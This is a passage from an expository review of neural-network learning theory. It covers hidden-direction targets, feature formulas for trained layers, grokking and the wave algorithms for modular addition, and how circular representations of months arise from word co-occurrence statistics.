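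Noise lengthens the wait, because a neuron with a tiny overlap has to take small steps to avoid losing it. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed grows roughly as $d$ for $k=1$, $d\log d$ for $k=2$ and $d^{k-1}$ for larger exponents, up to further logarithmic factors. In their simulations with 3,000 coordinates, runs on the target $z^2$ ($k=2$) used 300,000 examples, and runs on $z^3-3z$ used 90 million. Almost all the examples were used to escape the plateau, and individual runs took visibly different paths through it. When the neuron started with an overlap of 0.5, both targets were easy and the runs nearly coincided. Here, at least for one neuron, how the seed affects the time of a sudden gain follows from the equations.

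The steep power of $d$ depends on this training procedure as much as on the target. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) defines another exponent, $k^*$, for a broad class of efficient algorithms. These need about $d^{k^*/2}$ examples, and never fewer than about $d$. For almost all common targets, including polynomials such as $z^3-3z$, $k^*$ is at most 2, so about $d$ examples are enough. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent can come close to this if it trains one layer at a time, reuses its data and has a loss function suited to the target. The first layer has to train long enough for the directions to emerge from the noise, but not so long that every neuron turns towards the strongest one. Forecasting when an ability will appear would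 therefore require details of the training procedure as well as the task.

Abrupt gains can also come from adding data. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) derive a critical ratio of examples to input dimension $d$ at which gradient descent in a two-layer network begins to detect hidden directions. When a target has many directions of unequal strength, each can have its own threshold. In *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) let the strength of direction $i$ fall as $i^{-\gamma}$ and prove that the direction becomes detectable at about $i^{2\gamma}d$ examples. If $\gamma$ is 1, the tenth direction needs about 100 times as much data as the first. The error falls in steps as the directions become detectable one after another.

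This resembles the mode-by-mode learning of linear networks, but it doesn't require a linear network or tiny starting weights. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) shows that two-layer networks also learn such targets piece by piece from ordinary starting weights, through a different mechanism.

### A formula for the features of a trained layer

Results on hidden directions require a target that the theorist has constructed. The neural feature ansatz, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies to networks trained on real data. (An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer.) It concerns the matrix $W^\top W$, which records how strongly a layer with weights $W$ amplifies each direction of its input $h$:

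$$W^\top W \;\propto\; \left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_h f_i\,\nabla_h f_i^\top\right)^{s}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\nabla_h f_i$ measures how the network's output for example $i$ responds to small changes in $h$, and $s$ is an adjustable power. The formula means that a layer amplifies the directions to which the final output is most sensitive.

Researchers found that the formula held well in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. They also built it into a kernel method that has no neurons. The method fits the data, stretches the inputs along directions given by the formula, and repeats. It reproduced the delayed success on modular arithmetic that neural networks show. On 120 tabular data sets, its average accuracy was 85.1 percent, compared with 83.7 percent without the stretching.

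Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, asked why the guess works and derived an alternative, which they call FACT. The work appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR as *FACT* (2026). Suppose training includes weight decay of strength $\lambda$. When training has converged, the slope of the total loss is zero, so the pull of the data on $W$ exactly balances the shrinking. Multiplying this balance by $W^\top$ gives

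$$\lambda\,W^\top W = -\frac1n\sum_i q_i\,h_i^\top$$

where $h_i$ is the layer's input for example $i$, and $q_i$ lists the slopes of that example's loss as each entry of $h_i$ changes. No power needs adjusting. The kernel method worked about equally well with this formula, at 85.2 percent, and again reproduced the delayed success.

To distinguish the two formulas, Boix-Adsera and colleagues designed a target $\tau x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ with $\tau = 0.02$. Nearly every input was $(1,1,0,0)$, where small changes in $x_3$ or $x_4$ do not affect the output. The ansatz therefore predicts that the layer will amplify $x_1$ and $x_2$. But to fit the rare other inputs, the network must also learn the much larger term $x_3x_4$, which requires larger weights. After training, the cosine similarity to the actual matrix was 0.994 for FACT and below 0.068 for the ansatz. The two formulas also differ in deep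 linear networks, where the ansatz is correct only if $s$ equals one divided by the number of layers.

FACT has been proved only for the end of training with weight decay. In five-layer networks trained on small photographs, its agreement with the weights was low for most of training and then rose sharply. The right-hand side of the FACT equation also contains the trained network, so the equation gives a condition that the final features must satisfy rather than a way to calculate them directly from the data.

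### Estimating which layer will learn a feature

Exact theories of rich training often end in equations that only a computer can solve. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) instead estimates how quantities grow with the size of the problem, without calculating their exact values. It considers networks after very long, noisy training, when the final network is in effect a random draw that favours small weights and a good fit to the data. Networks that match the target are rare among random ones, so training needs enough examples to make drawing one likely. That number is roughly proportional to $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that a random network already matches the target.

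They estimate this number by comparing several ways in which the layers could come to match the target, and picking the one that needs the fewest examples. For the target $z^3-3z$ and a network with hidden layers of widths $N_1$ and $N_2$, learning takes about $d^3$ examples if both layers stay lazy. It takes about $\sqrt{N_2d}$ if some neurons in the second layer specialise in the hidden direction, and about $(N_1N_2d)^{1/3}$ if some in the first layer do so instead. With $d$ and both widths at 1,000, these formulas give a billion, 1,000 and 1,000 examples. Widening the first layer to 8,000 raises the last figure to 2,000 and leaves the others unchanged, so the feature should move to the second layer.

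In their experiments, as the first layer widened, the number of specialised neurons in it at first grew as predicted, and then specialised neurons appeared in the second layer instead. For a simplified attention layer, the data needed grew with the square root of the text's length, also as predicted. The theory predicts where a feature will form, which few theories do, but not when it will form during training. Rubin and colleagues have not yet treated several interacting features.

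### Directions without meanings

In all these calculations with hidden directions, the theorist puts the feature into the target and then asks whether the network will find it. The feature is a direction $u$, which could stand for anything. With several directions, there may be no answer to which features the network has found, because a multi-index target determines only the subspace that the directions span. For example, any function of $x_1$ and $x_2$ can also be written as a function of $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, and the general definition doesn't single out either pair as the real concepts.

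The usual choice of Gaussian inputs removes the other likely source of meaning, which is structure in the data. Independent Gaussian coordinates have the same distribution in every direction, so the inputs contain no clusters, categories or sequences for a network to learn. Rubin and colleagues use them as a neutral baseline and say they are not a good approximation to real data. The ansatz and FACT apply to real data, but they describe which directions a layer amplifies, and a person still has to work out what those directions represent. To derive a recognisable concept, a theory has to include the structure of the data that the concept comes from, as researchers try to do in theories of natural text.

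## Modular addition, a learned algorithm that appears late in training

In addition modulo 113, the numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 equals 37. Small transformers can learn this from examples, and researchers have worked out almost completely how some of them do it. The task therefore provides a learned feature with a clear meaning, which the theories of hidden directions lack. The networks first memorise their training examples and only much later begin to answer new questions correctly, an unusual delay that researchers call grokking.

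### Success long after memorising

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of operations such as addition modulo 97, division modulo 97 and combining permutations of five objects. Each network saw a random part of one table and had to fill in the rest. The symbols were arbitrary, so nothing in the input showed that 5 follows 4, or even that the symbols stood for numbers.

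A network trained on half of the division table got nearly all of those examples right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the unseen half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Its loss on that half kept rising until about step 100,000, which usually means that further training will only make a network worse.

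Less data made the delay much longer. When the training set held 25 to 30 percent of the permutation table, removing another 1 percent of the data raised the median time to success by 40 to 50 percent. Weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most other changes to the training. The networks did not learn to complete some tables in the steps allowed. For $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, they failed even after memorising 95 percent of the table.

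### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set). The network fitted the training pairs within about 1,400 epochs but succeeded on the other pairs only after about 10,000.

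The network represents numbers as points on circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits $ka/113$ of a full turn from the starting point. Adding two numbers becomes adding two angles, and passing a full turn has the same effect as starting again from 0. For $k=1$, the number 100 sits at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3 degrees. The angles add up to 477.9 degrees, or one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, which is the position of 37.

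The network does not store the angles directly. Its embedding layer turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle, and the attention and feed-forward layers then multiply and combine these values:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

A similar formula gives the sine. In the example, the right-hand side is $0.750\times(-0.935) - (-0.661)\times 0.354$, or about −0.47, which is the cosine of 117.9 degrees. Finally, the output weights compare the result with the position of every possible answer $c$ and give that answer the score

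$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The right answer, 37, scores 1, but with $k=1$, 38 scores 0.998, so the two are almost tied. No other single frequency does better. Because 113 is prime, changing $k$ only reorders the numbers around the circle, and the right answer always has two neighbours that score 0.998. For $k=14$ they are 29 and 45. The network separates the right answer from its neighbours by adding the scores from several frequencies, since numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually further apart on another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

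| Answer $c$ | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

If the five frequencies count equally, no wrong answer scores more than 2.59. A model's probabilities depend on the exponentials of its scores, so the size of the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score matters. To make the right answer about 150 times as probable as the highest-scoring wrong answer, the network would have to multiply the scores by about 3,200 with one frequency, but only by about 2 with these five. Weight decay penalizes large multipliers.

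Nanda and colleagues checked their description by altering the network. Of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing their activity with the formula's values did not affect accuracy. Keeping only the five frequencies in the output lowered the test loss by 70 percent. Deleting the ten corresponding directions from the neurons' activity (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) made the loss worse than random guessing.

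Four more networks, trained with other seeds, used the same algorithm, each with its own three or four frequencies, such as 40, 44 and 53. A theory might therefore predict from the task that the features will be waves, but it would need the starting weights to predict their frequencies.

### Progress that test accuracy does not show

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they defined two progress measures to look for it earlier in training. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting the five frequencies from the output, so it rises as the network relies more on them. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, so it falls as the network becomes able to compute the answer from them alone.

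| Epochs | Phase | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Flat | Rises | Begins to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary training and test losses barely moved while the network gradually shifted from a memorised solution to a general one. The sum of its squared weights fell during this time, which suggests that weight decay was driving the change. Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup, after a working circuit had already formed. Until then, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised solution had badly hampered the general one.

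The two measures can be calculated only after training, because Nanda and colleagues read the five frequencies off the finished network. They also describe a version that calculates the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and takes the highest value. Anyone using this version doesn't need to know which frequencies the network ends up using, only that it will use frequencies. Neither version predicts when the jump will come. All five networks finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, yet they generalised at different times.

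### Explanations of the delay

Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising the training data competes with the wave algorithm as a way of fitting it. Memorising takes more weight for every additional example, while the wave algorithm takes the same amount however many examples there are. With enough examples, weight decay therefore favours the algorithm, but the network memorises first because that solution is easier to reach.

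Their experimental results are consistent with this. Networks trained on at least 60 percent of the pairs generalised at once, those trained on 30 to 50 percent generalised late, and those trained on 10 or 20 percent had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. A modulus of 53 gives fewer pairs, so memorising them should require smaller weights, and the networks needed stronger weight decay to generalise. Nanda and colleagues present the mechanism as speculation. It predicts which changes will shorten or lengthen the delay, but not by how much.

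Weight decay is not always necessary for generalisation. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise without some form of regularisation, though dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, worked as well as weight decay did. But the original million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suspect that instabilities in the optimizer can have a similar effect.

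A late move from lazy to rich training would also produce a delay, even without weight decay. While training is lazy, the network fits its examples using random features that are useless for unseen pairs. It can form waves only once its representations start to change. The kernel method described earlier supports this idea, since it reproduced the delay by adjusting its features and had no neurons whose weights could shrink. If the idea is right, a larger output multiplier, which makes training lazier, should lengthen the delay. But this cannot explain every case of grokking either, because Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found it in linear regression, where the features are fixed.

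Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the overall size of the weights. The training loss plotted against this size typically looks like an L, and the test loss like a U. Large weights fit the training examples, but only weights of intermediate size also work on new ones, so a network that has memorised with large weights can't generalise until those weights shrink. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

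Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn the idea into a formula. Let $V$ be the sum of the squared weights, and let each step shrink it by a small fraction $\gamma$, which grows with the learning rate and the weight decay. The time from memorising to generalising is then roughly

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{V_{\text{memorised}}}{V_{\text{general}}}$$

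Truong and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form, so the formula is correct up to a constant factor if their assumptions hold. In their standard runs on addition modulo 97, $V$ fell from about 3,900 to about 300. The formula gives a delay of about 1,800 steps with their fitted shrinkage of 0.14 percent per step, and about 1,300 steps with the 0.2 percent that weight decay alone would produce. The measured delay averaged 1,000 steps.

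They tested the formula in 293 runs. The time to success was close to a linear function of one over the weight decay ($R^2 = 0.97$, where 1 is a perfect fit, though with only four values of weight decay) and of one over the learning rate ($R^2 = 0.92$). Across seven moduli, the measured and calculated delays had a correlation of 0.91.

These figures make the law look more exact than it is. Cutting the learning rate to a twentieth made the network take about 120 times as long, rather than the 20 times expected if $V$ behaved the same way at every learning rate. The formula also needs the value of $V$ after generalisation, which the researchers measured once the network had generalised. Forecasts made at the moment of memorising were off by 34.6 percent on average.

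Power and colleagues pointed out that, for a network, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as adding modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. Yet in the experiments by Truong and colleagues, the delay for multiplication modulo 97 was about 3.5 times as long as for addition modulo 97. Including zero, or changing the modulus by one, must therefore affect the delay a great deal. The law accounts for this difference only through the weights measured in each case. It also assumes that a general solution with small weights exists, and does not predict that this solution consists of waves.

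In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) apply the same formula to networks that rely on a shortcut before learning the intended features. They put coloured borders around small photographs so that the colour usually indicated the right label. With moderate weight decay, the weights first grew and then shrank, as the theory predicts. But the delay was not inversely proportional to the weight decay (correlation −0.43), whereas for modular arithmetic they report fits with an $R^2$ above 0.97.

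Truong and Truong also conjecture that abilities emerge in large language models because the difference in weight size between a shortcut and a better solution narrows as models grow, until training is long enough for the model to switch to the better solution. They have not tested this, and their argument conflicts with the theory behind it. They assume that the shortcut has the smaller weights, but the formula works only if the shortcut has the larger ones.

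### Deriving the waves

None of these explanations of the delay shows why the general solution should consist of waves. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) derives the waves for a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square the weighted sum of their inputs and whose weights start close to zero. The network receives each number as a fixed pattern of $p$ values, shifted by that number of places.

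Training alternates between plateaus and drops, as in the linear networks above. On a plateau, the neurons are too small to affect the output, but each slowly turns towards the direction that would reduce the remaining error fastest. Kunin and colleagues prove that this direction is a pure wave at the strongest frequency in the input pattern, and that there are no other local optima where a neuron could get stuck. Six such neurons are enough to learn that frequency completely. The remaining neurons then turn towards the next strongest frequency, and the process repeats.

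The theory gives the size of each drop in the loss and a lower bound on the time before it. For a frequency of strength $s$, the minimum wait is proportional to $p^{3/2}/s^3$, so halving the strength multiplies the minimum wait by eight, other things being equal. Kunin and colleagues tested this with $p=20$ and a pattern made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the loss starts at 6.56 and drops to 1.56, then 0.31, then 0. The network learned the waves from strongest to weakest, and a simulation of the theory closely matched its path.

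Here the data, the architecture and the training rule together determine a recognisable concept in a nonlinear network. But the network trains on all possible pairs, so the theory cannot explain why success on unseen pairs comes late. The proof also treats the neurons in each group as growing together, and nobody has proved in general that this simplified process matches gradient descent.

The theory cannot predict the order of the frequencies in Nanda's networks either. Those networks had a separate input for each number, a pattern that contains every frequency at the same strength, so something else must determine the order. The random starting weights are the natural candidate, and different seeds did lead to different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the waves emerge in two-layer networks by a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which the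 random starting weights determine which parts of a network succeed. It uses the same mechanism to explain the whole course of grokking, from memorising to late success.

Other derivations concern the final solution rather than how training reaches it. Yuandong Tian's 2024 argument, for example, relies on the algebra of the possible solutions and a preference for simple ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) mentions a proof that the wave solution maximises the margin, the gap between the right answer and its closest rival. Such results can explain why a network ends up with waves, but not when the waves appear during training.

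### Different algorithms for the same task

Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing the training settings can change the algorithm that a network learns for modular addition. They called the method described above the Clock, and an alternative the Pizza. A network that uses the Pizza averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle instead of multiplying their sines and cosines. The midpoint lies at half the sum of the two angles, so doubling its angle gives the sum. Its distance from the centre of the circle is

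$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{113}\right)\right|$$

For 100 and 50, this distance is only 0.18 at $k=1$, which gives a weak signal, but it is 0.82 at $k=14$. How strongly a frequency contributes therefore depends on the difference between the two numbers in the Pizza, but not in the Clock. Both algorithms place the numbers on circles and can give the right answers, so finding circles in a network does not show which algorithm it uses.

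*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions. Earlier work had found that fully connected networks with one hidden layer used every available frequency, a number equal to about half the modulus, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which process their inputs one after another, also use only a few frequencies. All three kinds of network use waves, but whether they share an algorithm depends on how much detail, such as the number of frequencies, counts as part of it. A theory that predicts "the algorithm" would first have to specify this.

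### Why the explanation may not carry over

Modular addition has an exact symmetry, since adding 1 to either input always moves the answer by 1. The numbers form a group, and mathematicians usually describe groups of this kind with waves. Researchers therefore had a good idea of what to look for, and only 56 frequencies to check. *A Toy Model of Universality* calls Fourier transforms, which split patterns into waves, "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task".

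Even closely related tasks are harder to analyse. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some modular operations have no algorithm that can be written as a formula. It also finds that different measures track progress on different operations. For addition, a good indicator is how few frequencies dominate the weights, while for multiplication it is whether the waves are mostly sines or mostly cosines. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking weakens as the number of inputs to add rises from two to five.

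The long delay also depends on training repeatedly on a small set of examples. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new examples at every step. The loss still fell in sudden drops, one for each digit of the answer, but training and test loss fell together. When they limited the training set to 700 examples, the gap between memorising and generalising returned. Suddenness and delay therefore need separate explanations. Large language models train on far more varied text, so an explanation of their sudden gains cannot rely on a long period of memorising a few thousand examples.

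Measures like excluded loss can't be used for most abilities, because nobody can write down the right algorithm in advance. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models would need measures that do not depend on the task. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) tests one such measure on networks that predict time series. The measure compares how well a compressed summary of the network's activity predicts the summary's own future with how well individual neurons predict it. The measure fell and then rose while the loss decreased steadily, and its final value was a good predictor of how well the network handled new data. It detects that a representation is changing but does not identify what the network has learned.

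Kunin and colleagues cite two studies that found the same waves in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic. But arithmetic is one of the few things a language model learns that have the same exact structure as the toy task.

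## Why the months form a circle inside language models

Language models represent the months of the year as points on a circle, much as the networks in the last section did with numbers. Those networks were trained on a cyclic task, but a language model only learns to predict ordinary text. Researchers have derived the circle from how often words occur near each other in that text. This is one of the few cases in which a theory derives the representation of a recognisable concept from natural data.

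### Circles, curves and maps

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such shapes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They then grouped the dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions. The days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order in the plane of one group, and the months did the same in the plane of another. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century also lay around a circle in order.

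Other studies found maps and longer timelines. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used linear probes to read latitude, longitude and dates from the activations Llama 2 models produce for names of places and events. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, fitted a curve to the representations of 29,503 songs, books and films from 1950 to 2020, and a surface to those of 17,381 places in the mainland United States.

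At least some models use the circles. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 questions of the form "Four months from January is", and Mistral 7B answered 125. Engels and colleagues moved a day or month to another position on its circle and replaced the rest of the activation at that token with its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. But GPT-2 also has the circles and got only 10 questions right, so having the circles isn't enough to do this arithmetic.

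### The linear representation hypothesis

These shapes conflict with the common assumption that each feature is a direction. Engels and colleagues treat this as the first of two claims that make up the linear representation hypothesis. The second is that an activation vector is a sum of a few such features:

$$x = \sum_i f_i\,v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and the number $f_i$ gives its strength and is usually zero. Researchers have found single directions for many properties, including whether a statement is true and the birth year of a person.

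A position on a circle takes two numbers, a cosine and a sine. Engels and colleagues asked when two such numbers belong to one feature. Latitude and longitude could count as two features if they varied independently, and breeds of dog could count as many features, of which only one is active at a time. A circle fits neither description, because knowing the cosine leaves at most two possible values for the sine, however the axes are rotated. The circle is therefore an exception to the first claim, but it is still linear in a weaker sense, since it lies in a flat plane that a linear probe can find.

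It is unclear how common such exceptions are. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a measure of how hard they were to split. Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and did not know whether the models had few such features or their method had missed them.

Points can also form a circle without the positions between them representing intermediate values. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves Monday slightly towards Sunday, as if positions on the circle represented the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, although neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to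 the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. They conclude that the circle works more like seven separate states than a continuous scale. They also cite a 2026 study in which Feucht and colleagues found that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, so a model can have a circle without using it for arithmetic.

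### From word counts to a circle

In February 2026 Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle for word embeddings. These are older, simpler models, such as word2vec, that give each word one vector regardless of context. They learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together within a short window of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, the relevant table is

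$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than they would by chance, and zero if they are unrelated. It is close to $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, known as pointwise mutual information.

Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that training such a model roughly amounts to choosing word vectors whose dot products match this table, $w_i\cdot w_j \approx M_{ij}$. As with deep linear networks, the solution comes from splitting the table into modes. Here each mode is an eigenvector, a pattern over the words that multiplication by the table only rescales, by a factor $\lambda$ called the eigenvalue. In the simplest version, an embedding with $d$ dimensions keeps the $d$ modes with the largest positive eigenvalues. A word's coordinate along each mode is $\sqrt\lambda$ times the word's entry in that mode.

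Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same entry as November and December, or December and January. Each row of the table is then the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant, and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines whatever the entries are.

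A table with links only between neighbouring months shows why. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise, and take the pattern $\cos(2\pi kj/12)$, where $j$ is the number of the month and $k$ the number of full waves in a year. Multiplying by the table replaces each month's value with the sum of its two neighbours' values:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(j-1)}{12}+\cos\frac{2\pi k(j+1)}{12} = 2\cos\frac{2\pi k}{12}\;\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12}$$

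The same pattern comes back, multiplied by $2\cos(2\pi k/12)$. The same is true of the sine.

| Waves per year, $k$ | Eigenvalue | Number of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | −1.73 | 2 |
| 6 | −2 | 1 |

The pattern with $k=0$ has the same value for every month, so it doesn't distinguish them. The next two, with $k=1$, are the cosine and sine with one wave per year. Used as coordinates, they put month $j$ at $30j$ degrees on a circle of radius 0.54, with January at 30 degrees, April at 120 and July at 210. The pair with $k=2$ forms a smaller circle of radius 0.41, which the months go around twice a year. Plotting one of its coordinates as a height above the first circle gives a saddle shape, which researchers call a Pringle after the crisp.

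In real text, the association between two months fades roughly exponentially with the time between them. All the eigenvalues are then positive, and they fall steadily as the waves get shorter. If the association falls to 37 percent of its strength with every three months of separation, the second circle has a little under 60 percent of the radius of the first.

Years do not wrap round as months do, because the first and last years have neighbours on only one side. Their patterns are still waves, but the waves do not fit a whole number of times into the period, so the years form an open curve. The slowest wave rises for most of the period, so a linear probe can use it to estimate the date roughly, and faster waves make the estimate more precise. Karkada and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probe's squared error that shrinks in proportion to $1/r$ on a line and $1/\sqrt r$ on a map, where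 $r$ is the number of components used. Halving this bound therefore takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places.

### Tests on text and on language models

Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings for 25,000 words from 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They used the word counts to measure how quickly the association fades, then calculated the shapes. The months formed the predicted circle, except for "May", which is displaced because it is also a verb. The years from 1700 to 2020 formed the predicted curve, with kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the wars that they weakly break the symmetry. The theory gave the right frequencies and relative sizes of the waves but usually the wrong absolute sizes, partly because about half of the real table's eigenvalues are negative, which the simple version does not allow for.

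The same shapes appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a language model, for months, years and US states. In EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole sentences into vectors, the researchers tested only the 48 contiguous states, where the leading patterns varied slowly across the map as predicted. These comparisons were mostly visual. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) later measured the fit for the months, using word embeddings from a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. The interval between months alone explained 87 percent of the variation in the months' table. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the months were shuffled.

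One test seems at first to contradict the derivation. Karkada and colleagues set the table entry for every pair of months to zero, as if the months were unrelated, which erased the information from passages where two months occur together. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order, and the products of the months' vectors closely matched the erased entries.

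The months' co-occurrences with other words still carry the information. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues show that if many words depend on the season, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of such words, and the 144 erased entries become too small a part of the table to disturb the waves. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The effect requires an embedding with far fewer dimensions than there are words, because otherwise the embedding could reproduce the zeros.

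This shows that the circle reflects a property of the whole vocabulary, which makes the theory more plausible for large models trained on messy text. However, the researchers changed the table of statistics behind the word embeddings, not the training text of a language model. Nobody has yet shown that changing these statistics in the training text would change the circle in a language model.

### From months to chords and stars

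Shifting every month by the same number of places is an example of a symmetry. In October 2026 Storan and colleagues extended the derivation to any group, meaning a set of moves that can be combined and undone. They assume that applying the same move to two words leaves their entry in the table unchanged, and prove that the embedding then consists of the group's basic patterns, called its irreducible representations. For the months, these are the sines and cosines above.

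The musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The moves are transposition, which shifts all the notes equally, and inversion, which mirrors them, swapping major and minor. A table with exactly this symmetry explained 82 percent of the variation in the real table. In the strongest pair of waves, each semitone is a turn of 150 degrees around the circle. G is seven semitones above C, so it lands at 1,050 degrees, which is the same position as 330 degrees, right next to C. Neighbours are therefore a fifth apart, which makes this the circle of fifths that music students learn.

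For the night sky, the moves are rotations of a sphere. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) asked seven large models what lies near each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, a linear fit to the activations could locate objects left out of the fitting, with a median error as low as 12 to 21 degrees. They also asked whether word statistics could explain the sphere. According to the theory of Storan and colleagues, word statistics could explain it if how often two objects appear together in text depends only on the angle between them.

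The theory also predicts finer patterns. The patterns on a sphere, called spherical harmonics, come in groups. The three broadest are the coordinates of a point on the sphere, followed by five finer ones, then seven. Storan and colleagues found the groups in this order in five of the seven models.

| Structure | Already observed? | Cosine similarity to the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Months on a circle | Yes | 0.96 |
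| Chords on the circle of fifths | Yes | 0.98 |
| Sky objects on a sphere | Yes | 0.92 |
| Finer patterns on the sky | No | 0.73 |

The two sky figures come from one model, Mistral Large 2, and shuffling the objects gave only 0.12 and 0.17. The finer patterns are the extension's clearest new prediction. The original theory also predicted how fast a probe's error falls and the exact curves that appear when any two waves of the years are plotted against each other. Karkada and colleagues confirmed both predictions in word embeddings.

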